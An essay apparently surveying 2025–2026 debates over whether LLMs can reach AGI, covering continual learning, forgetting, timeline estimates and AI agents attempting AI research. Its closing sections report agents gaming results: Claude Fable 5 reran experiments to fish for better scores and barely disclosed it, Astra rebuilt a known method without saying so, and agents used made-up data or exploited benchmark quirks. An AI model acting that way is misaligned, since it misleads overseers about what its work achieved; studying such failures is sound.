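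Astra uses symbols in another sense. While playing, it invented a compact notation for the objects in a game, their positions and the rules it had found, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this extraordinarily vindicating. It supports his view that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems. It gives much less support to the view that programmers must add the symbolic part, because a trained network produced the notation by itself, in text and without a code interpreter.

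Astra went further in a separate test where it had an interpreter. It wrote its own programs for a maze game, including one to find routes and one to predict the guards' movements, and compared their predictions with what happened. This is close to the program search that Chollet wanted, except that an LLM proposes the programs. *Schema* (2026) uses the same idea to build an agent that learns how an unknown environment works by writing a program that describes it. The team that won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June also had a small open LLM play by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images.

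Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system that uses no neural network and instead searches for the programs that describe each puzzle most compactly. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so each evidently solves some puzzles that the other can't. GPT-6.2 scores far higher, at 95.8%, but costs far more, so symbolic search may be worth adding for efficiency even where LLMs can do without it.

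An LLM combined with a proof checker is a clearer case of a hybrid, because the checker can guarantee that a proof is correct and an LLM can't. But a checker can't suggest what to prove or how to prove it. In the Jacobian case, verifying the counterexample symbolically was easy, but finding it was hard. These systems are hybrids in a broad sense and fit claim (b), but they lack the built-in knowledge of the world that Marcus also asked for. He now says that the key question is how robust Astra's symbolic models are, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world, where no checker can detect the model's mistakes.

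## The argument that AI must keep learning after training

GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights, so nothing it learned would carry over to a new session. Some researchers think this is the main thing that separates LLMs from general intelligence. They argue that AGI needs continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release through lasting changes to itself, without losing earlier skills. People learn this way all their lives, as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, but most current AI systems do not.

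### Weights and notes

Training changes a model's weights and so affects how it responds to every future input, whereas a note added to the context affects only the responses generated while the note is there.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel guessed that people who join Sutskever's company become net productive within six months. An accountant who joined a firm would work about 1,000 hours in that time. She might keep a file of notes on her clients, but much of what made her useful wouldn't be in it. She would notice an odd invoice before she could explain what was odd about it, and she would no longer make the mistakes of her first weeks. A model in the same job would be the same network after six months, with a longer file to read before each task. The file would also have to leave a lot out. If the accountant read and heard 5,000 words an hour, she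 would take in five million words in six months, while a context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000. The model would probably know far more accounting than she did at the start, so she could be behind it in the first week and still overtake it within six months.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to go on training the model while it works. The trouble is that a network uses the same weights for many skills, and a training step on a new example takes no account of the others. For a small step of size η, the effect on the loss for an old task is approximately:

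change in old loss ≈ −η × (gradient of old loss · gradient of new loss)

The old skill improves too if the two gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse if they point in opposing directions. During pretraining, each step averages over text from many fields, which keeps any one field from overwriting the rest. An assistant that learns at work gets a stream of similar examples, such as invoices, and after enough steps it may lose some of its ability in other areas, such as French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

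Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the effect in 2025 by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. The model learned the new facts about equally well with each of the three methods below.

| What training changed | Fall in score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small set of added weights (LoRA) | 71% |
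| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The last method needs a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Training changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. The result suggests that forgetting depends heavily on which weights change, so learning doesn't have to cause it. But the experiment used a small model and simple facts, which are easier to keep separate than an accountant's habits.

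Richard Sutton is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about the company he founded with Javed, his former student, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He would also use continual backprop, a method that keeps adding units with random weights.

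The published evidence for continual backprop concerns networks that lose the ability to learn new tasks, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a network has already learned. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and his colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy on the current task gradually fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, and adding fresh random units prevented the decline. Javed also says that one can't simply switch on the new algorithms in an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start, along with everything else. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works in a model as large as an LLM.

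### Experience and reward

Sutton gives reasons for continual learning besides forgotten clients in a paper with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people limits how capable an AI can become. New theorems and technologies are not in human data, and the best of that data is running out. Human feedback doesn't remove this limit, because a rater who judges an answer without seeing its consequences will mark down a good strategy that people undervalue. Silver and Sutton conclude that rewards should come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Since important consequences can take months to appear, they think an agent should learn from one long stream of experience instead of separate short conversations.

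Their example is a health assistant. A user asks to get fitter, and a network turns this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user is dissatisfied, the network adjusts the mix of measurements. A little human feedback can thus direct a lot of learning from measurements. They cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, as evidence that experience can exceed human data. It started from about 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

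Silver and Sutton's essay is compatible with claim (b), an LLM extended by reinforcement learning and memory. They write that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and in a footnote they count adaptation within the context as learning.

Sutton took a harder line that September in Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He said LLMs are the wrong place to start because they have no goal, and so no standard for judging one action better than another. They predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response, and an unexpected response doesn't change them. Patel objected that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that in mathematics the consequences follow from known rules, but the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

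Sutton is right about pretraining alone, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. His objection has less force against models that developers later train with rewards for making programs run. Li and colleagues also used simulated environments to show that LLMs can learn to predict the results of actions, though from recordings that researchers had collected. Patel made a broader reply in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that human text may be like fossil fuel, which isn't renewable but wasn't a dead end for civilisation either. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

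They also disagree about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a thin layer on top of the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. Most paid work depends on that layer, and if it is what matters for AGI, the way squirrels learn is a poor guide to building it.

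Sutton's best argument does not depend on a theory of goals. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. For example, no training set contains the preferences of a client who signed up yesterday. An agent therefore has to keep learning on the job, though the argument does not show that it must store what it learns in its weights.

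### Why people generalise better

Sutskever thinks the deeper fault lies in how models learn. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel. He described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second one and then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent results on difficult tests.

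He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, he said, because companies collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. Developers may also unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

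Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. Patel objects that the second student's 100 hours come on top of a lifetime of other learning, which may be comparable to pretraining. Sutskever replies that a 15-year-old has taken in only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, though in more depth.

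This is the technical basis for his remark about a return to an "age of research". He dates the previous age of research from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He also thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, a human being isn't an AGI. He pictures superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor.

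Generalisation and continual learning are separate problems, but solving one is less useful while the other remains unsolved. If the accountant drops a bad habit after five corrections, a model that learns a hundred times more slowly would need 500, even if it updated its weights all day, and no employer would have the patience to give them. Astra's efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that the gap has narrowed for small rules that a model can hold in its context, but much weaker evidence about how many examples a model needs before a skill is in its weights. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had published no research by August 2026. His remedy is therefore much harder to assess than his description of the fault.

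### Whether a model can learn by imitation how to learn

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a more formal objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a transformer that watches another AI, a deep Q-network, learn the video game Breakout. The Q-network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps by adjusting them, while the transformer learns to predict its moves at every stage. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving as the Q-network did.

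Byrnes says no, because the original Q-network improved through an algorithm that kept changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every program and would eventually find and run the Q-network's learning algorithm, but a transformer's training searches only among the functions that a transformer can compute. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it, in which case the learning comes from that algorithm and not from imitation.

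By the same reasoning, Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that takes him from one to the other, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work on a field nobody has written about. He doesn't claim in the post that LLMs can't lead to superintelligence, and he leaves open whether developers could add a real learning algorithm to one, though he doubts they could.

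In comments under the post, Byrnes makes a stronger claim with a thought experiment. He imagines developers training an LLM on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. He argues that understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and matrix multiplication first, and that each new idea takes up some of the network's layers. For every token, the model has to work through the whole chain of ideas again within a fixed number of layers. A człowiek's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so by the third week the early chapters are easy.

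A commenter answered that if the model works out what a matrix is, it can write a good explanation into its context, and its early layers can use that explanation from then on. The stored activations would serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, and the model's own notes just add more of the same. The commenter's best response was that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. He also thought that automating AI research might need few new concepts, since the existing ones leave plenty of easy improvements to find.

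Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. Tests on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, are a partial substitute. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and a word list in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. This fits Byrnes's view that a model has trouble absorbing a new system of concepts from its context, although a 2024 model is weak evidence about those of late 2026. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle whether he is right, since they mostly build on known concepts.

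### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training lets a network train on its input while it reads. After each piece of text x(t), part of the network takes a small training step:

W(t) = W(t−1) − η × gradient of loss(W(t−1), x(t))

W stands for the weights that may change and η for the step size. The loss can be the usual one for next-token prediction. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a version for long texts. The model attended directly only to the last 8,000 or so tokens and compressed everything earlier into the weights of some of its layers. They trained it beforehand so that its starting weights would respond well to such updates. With 3 billion parameters, it gained as much from longer contexts as a standard transformer did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. It was far worse than the standard transformer at finding a detail hidden in a long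 text. The updates also lasted for only one text, so they did not give the model a lasting memory.

A model needs suitable training examples to learn something permanently, and raw experience often doesn't provide them. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote out implications of it, and trained on them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the material that led to better answers when the passage was no longer in the context.

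| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's first attempts at study material | 39.7% |
| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's material after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The model learned almost nothing from reading the passage repeatedly, but much more from rewriting it. It still had the old problem of forgetting, though, and got steadily worse on earlier passages as it studied new ones.

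Storing a document takes fewer resources if the original weights are left alone and a small correction is added to them. LoRA, the method in the second row of the forgetting table, expresses the correction to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These numbers normally come from training too, but Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, uses a second network to produce them directly from a document. A commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA against Byrnes's argument. Byrnes replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense, which is building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones.

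### Memory at several speeds

Researchers at Google led by Ali Behrouz have tried to add a kind of memory between the context, which changes with every token, and the fixed weights. Their Titans system has a small memory network that trains as it reads. In simplified notation:

update(t) = η × update(t−1) − θ × gradient of the memory's error on x(t)

memory(t) = (1 − α) × memory(t−1) + update(t)

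A surprising input produces a large error and so a large change to the memory. The term with η carries some of the surprise over to the next few inputs, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising input. The term with α makes old content fade, which frees space. The network learns how strongly to apply each term during its main training. This memory is similar to the add-on module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested for long-term storage.

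The same group's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a chain of networks that update at different intervals. The fastest might change every few hundred tokens and the slowest almost never, so that passing details affect only the fast networks and the slow ones retain older knowledge. Their model Hope, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 57.2% on standard language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 52.3% for a transformer. This shows that the design doesn't harm ordinary performance, but it would take a test lasting weeks to show that the model can learn on the job.

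### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Sutskever explained to Patel that a model in reasoning training usually learns nothing from a task until it has proposed a complete solution. This delay is tolerable for an hour-long problem but hardly for a six-month project.

The classic answer is a value function, a running estimate V of how well things will turn out. Sutton's method of temporal-difference learning compares the estimates before and after each step:

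error = reward + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% after taking a piece. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the error is +0.2, and the player can reinforce the move without waiting for the end of the game. Sutton told Patel that a company founder learns from signs of progress in the same way, although the payoff may be ten years off. Good estimates are hard to get in open-ended work, and DeepSeek's researchers reported trouble learning them for written reasoning. Sutskever still expects such estimates to become useful, but only to save time, because he thinks training without them would reach the same result more slowly.

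Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than training on worked examples. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found this in 2025 when both methods taught a new task equally well. A model that learns from its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does, so less of it has to change. Training on longer tasks also rewards a model for learning within the task, for instance by keeping better notes, which could reduce the need to change its weights during use.

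### Whether notes and retraining can do the same work

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, even without a breakthrough in updating weights, long contexts, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could produce something that functions as if it learned on the job. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that a whole system can learn continually even if the LLM inside it does not. Companies have practical reasons to prefer written notes to weight updates. A manager can read and correct notes, confidential facts stay out of a shared model, and the same file works with next year's model, whereas on-the-job training of weights would have to be repeated.

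Experiments partly support this. In 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had models keep a growing "playbook" of lessons from earlier tasks, which beat other strong methods by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. Their experiments also suggest that models can lose lessons stored in text, as well as those stored in weights. When a model using an older method rewrote its whole file of notes, one revision cut the file from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes. The playbook avoids this by adding and editing separate entries.

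Frequent retraining, unlike the other replies, does change the weights. People who rely on it accept that lasting skill belongs in the weights and dispute only how often they must change. The programming tool Cursor retrains the model that suggests a user's next edit, based on which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 it reported collecting the data for each new version in about two hours, from a service that handles more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this counts as continual learning but is inefficient, since it works only with large batches of data from many people. A user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with 100,000 others. Most jobs, like the accountant's, provide a single stream of experience.

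These results make it likely that notes and retraining can cover much ordinary work, where the model already has the concepts and lacks only local facts. They don't show whether the same methods work when the model lacks the concepts. Byrnes compares relying on notes to owning mathematics books without having read them, which doesn't make someone a mathematician.

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would separate the two views if researchers added a second model, identical except that it also trains on the textbooks. If the model with frozen weights could extend the subject, he would be wrong about context. If only the second model could, he would be right that understanding has to be in the weights. If both failed, the problem would be how models generalise, as Sutskever thinks, and changing the weights more often would not fix it.

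A more practical test would give two copies of a model the same job for six months at equal cost. One copy could only keep notes, while the other could also update its weights. The important result would be how each copy's performance changed over time. Notes should help most in the first weeks, when the missing facts are simple. If weights must change for learning to continue, the copy with only notes should then level off while the other keeps improving. The copy that updates its weights would also have to keep its unrelated skills. Common benchmarks can't measure this because they test a model only once. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, has made the same criticism and is designing tests that measure how much an agent improves, including when the conditions it has learned about change.

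## If a new paradigm is needed, how long it would take

People who think LLMs will fall short of AGI often conclude that AGI must be far away. That conclusion also assumes that researchers will take a long time to find a better paradigm and that companies will then take a long time to develop it. Expert forecasts are too unstable to support either assumption. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

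### The Lindy estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged both premises in May 2026. He asks how far back in the development of LLMs researchers would have to go to start on a different approach. The milestones he uses are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace LLMs, so his approach needs an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

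To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

P = t / (t + x)

The formula is exact if today is equally likely to fall at any point in the thing's lifetime. The transformer has gone nine years without a comparably important successor. It will go another three only if today falls within the first three quarters of its lifetime, since nine is three quarters of twelve. The chance of that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. The median wait is nine years. For deep learning, which is 16 years old, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance of an equally large advance within about five. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI also think it will take about three to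 five years.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years. It therefore supports being very unsure about the date more than expecting an early one.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Raising the formula to a power k keeps its general shape but changes how quickly the chance of survival falls. Alexander's version has k = 1.

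| k | Transformer-sized advance: 25% chance within | Even chance within | Advance the size of deep learning: 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 years | 27 years | 12 years | 48 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 9 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |

Nine years without a successor can't show which row is right. Alexander thinks the wait is probably shorter than his figures, and calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound. He accepts that easy discoveries come first, but says fields usually attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances about constant. AI research has grown faster than almost any field before it, and AI itself will soon add to the workforce. These are reasons to prefer a higher k. But if the remaining ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, k is below 1 and his estimate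 isn't an upper bound.

### Which events to count

Lindy's law uses only the time since the last advance, not the gaps between earlier ones. In Alexander's list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. If deep learning and the transformer are the only advances since 1967 at least as large as the transformer, and the rate is constant, then two advances in 59 years give an even chance of another within about 20 years and a 25% chance within eight and a half. Alexander could fairly reply that very few people worked on neural networks for most of that time.

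The transformer also probably wasn't a single event. Researchers had used attention in machine translation for about three years before 2017, and a paper published half a year after the transformer showed that the error of older text networks also fell along a power law as training data grew. If the transformer combined many smaller steps, its successor may arrive in pieces too, in which case no single waiting time would describe it.

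People also recognise such advances late. The transformer was at first a better way to translate, and few people in 2017 would have called it the start of a new paradigm. Its successor may already have been published, and LeCun would say that he proposed it in 2022. The remaining wait could therefore be shorter than any of these calculations suggest.

A more basic problem is that the formula estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, which may not be the one AGI requires. If AGI requires two transformer-sized advances, and researchers look for them independently, the chance of finding both within three years is about 6%.

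### From discovery to a working system

Alexander thinks a new paradigm would take less time to develop than the last one. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. If someone found the right method in 2030, a leading company could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain.

But computing power was only part of the delay. Chatbots also needed training on human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. A new paradigm may also need further inventions, or data that nobody has collected. RoboJEPA used far less computation than a leading LLM, yet a shortage of varied robot recordings already seemed to limit it. A very different method might also run poorly on today's chips.

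Companies would have to be willing to switch, too. Alexander expects them to ignore alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. That is plausible if LLMs stop improving abruptly. If the gains shrink gradually, there may be no clear moment to switch, and the proposals may be immature because few people worked on them. Chollet has argued that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because leading companies stopped publishing their research and LLMs drew attention away from other AI research.

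Cheap computing does help small groups that don't need a company's permission. One reader of Steven Byrnes's work estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. For the first time, many groups can afford to experiment at that scale. Even so, the reader put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than about 25% on these grounds alone. For comparison, Alexander's formula gives a 53% chance of a transformer-sized advance in the same period.

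### Byrnes's picture of a sudden arrival

Byrnes, who doubts that imitation can teach an LLM how to keep learning, agrees with LeCun that LLMs won't reach AGI, but he finds little comfort in this. In 2025 he argued that the next paradigm will resemble how the human brain learns, will look unimpressive until late, and will then pass human level within two years at most, possibly within a single training run. He expects it to arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years.

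Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He sees it as one general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to develop farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He guesses that a machine with this core could train from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train the LLMs of 2022.

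The late arrival follows from how such a system would learn. An LLM becomes useful early because it picks up human knowledge by imitation, but Byrnes thinks it can't go far beyond that knowledge. A brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. In the meantime, LLMs would do everything useful better, so it would attract little money or attention. By the time it could do what LLMs can't, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle. Developers could then make it faster and larger and run many copies. Byrnes estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* puts a comparable stretch at millions of person-years.

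Critics answer that developers could also use speed, size and copying to make up for a weaker algorithm before it reaches human level. The first useful versions would then be mediocre, and progress from there would be gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets the system impress people but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. This is a weak argument, because people often discover bottlenecks only when they reach them.

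Several readers also doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple, since a short genome can rely on a great deal of chemistry and development outside it. One calculated that if each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needs a one-byte parameter, a model of the brain would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming graphics card. Byrnes bases his much lower figure on his own theory of what the brain computes, which most neuroscientists would not regard as settled.

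The history of machine learning also suggests that progress comes in small steps. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the time 15-fold using 21 separate innovations. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* ranks the Muon optimiser, a new way of calculating each update to the weights, among the deepest of these, and it saved 21%. Newer designs for text networks, such as Mamba, have performed about as well as the transformer. Supporters of scaling take this as a sign that architecture matters little. Byrnes can answer that all these designs share the approach he thinks is wrong, so their results are weak evidence about a method outside it.

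The cortex shows that a far more efficient way of learning exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the method will arrive suddenly. Still, if Byrnes is even partly right, consistently disappointing results from non-LLM research would not show that AGI is far away, because the method would look unpromising until shortly before it worked.

### A few breakthroughs on top of LLMs

An intermediate view, between Alexander's leap to a new branch and scaling alone, is that LLMs need a few large additions. Its most prominent supporter is Demis Hassabis, who recently moved from running Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In an interview with Big Technology, a technology newsletter, he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He listed much the same missing pieces as he had at Davos, and added context windows that keep only what is important. He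 said scaling existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet on needing something new.

His forecasts have shortened quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October he expected it within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a profile published in Mint, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He has not lowered his standard for AGI, which is still a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain.

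Alexander's formula gives only an 18 to 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance in two to three years. To expect AGI that soon, Hassabis must think that the missing breakthroughs are smaller than the transformer, that they have already been partly made, or that discoveries now come much faster. The size of the breakthroughs matters most. Alexander's list dates reasoning training to 2024, so the formula gives an even chance of another advance as large as reasoning training within two years. Memory that lasts between sessions might be an advance of that size. Hassabis knows about unreleased work at one of the leading companies, which makes his forecast more informative than an outsider's. He also has a company to promote, and has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

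### Whether LLMs could invent their successor

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. He wrote that a million-dollar prize had produced no proof, and that the missing idea might still turn out to be elegant. Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude, as Faisal's article on the 2026 ARC Prize results reports. The example still shows that people can fail to find a valuable idea for more than 160 years, but now also that an LLM can help them find one.

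If LLMs can do the same for AI research, they might reach AGI indirectly, by inventing the paradigm that replaces them. The time since the last human discovery would then be a poor guide to how long a new paradigm will take. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, like programming libraries or search engines. Some sceptics go further and hold that LLMs can't invent a really new method, because they work only with concepts that people have given them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that LLMs can produce new knowledge, but people had stated those problems exactly, which nobody can do for the missing paradigm.

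*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Its researchers chose a recent training method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

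On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, and Epoch AI put its gain at 2% of SDPO's. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

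The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its results. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So the difficulty lay in making a known idea work as well as in coming up with it.

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set a more open task in July 2026. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent for six days, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 each for model use, plus processor time. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, as reported in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended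 AI research assignment*.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team published by AI as Normal Technology, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed course again. When their own AI reviewers pointed out faults, they added caveats instead of running new experiments. Both agents spent less than half their budgets, and one stopped seven hours early.

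The scores are rough because they cover only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers and might prefer their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are also well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them. A much larger study, in which 936 agents each led a project on a broad theme that people had chosen, found a similar weakness. The agents' papers scored higher than human ones on rigour, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*.

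Agents do much better when a single number measures success. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models in five days, whereas two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven. But their best method brought no significant gain on one of Anthropic's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents had exploited quirks of the small models they practised on. A new paradigm would have to keep working as models grow.

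### What the tests leave out

In these experiments agents work almost alone, but at AI companies researchers choose the questions and let agents do much of the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A person with good judgment could use such agents to test many more ideas, even if the agents never had a good idea themselves. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an independent evaluator, found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help.

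A model's success can also depend greatly on who gives it the task. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* recounts that after OpenAI's internal model disproved Erdős's conjecture, a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. A model that fails with one set of instructions may therefore succeed with another, although people can more easily guide a model toward an answer they already know.

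Each test also used one fixed budget. METR (2026) observes that agents tend to beat people on research problems when both have small budgets and fall behind when both have large ones, because the returns on agents' work shrink faster. A result from a single budget can't show the budget at which people overtake agents, or how quickly that point is changing. Finding a new paradigm requires a large budget, which is where agents are weakest relative to people. But thousands of agents could try different ideas, and only one would have to succeed.

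The human standard was also unusually high, because Epoch compared the models with a published method that worked rather than with what a typical researcher would invent in the same time. Most researchers who try to beat a strong baseline probably fail too.

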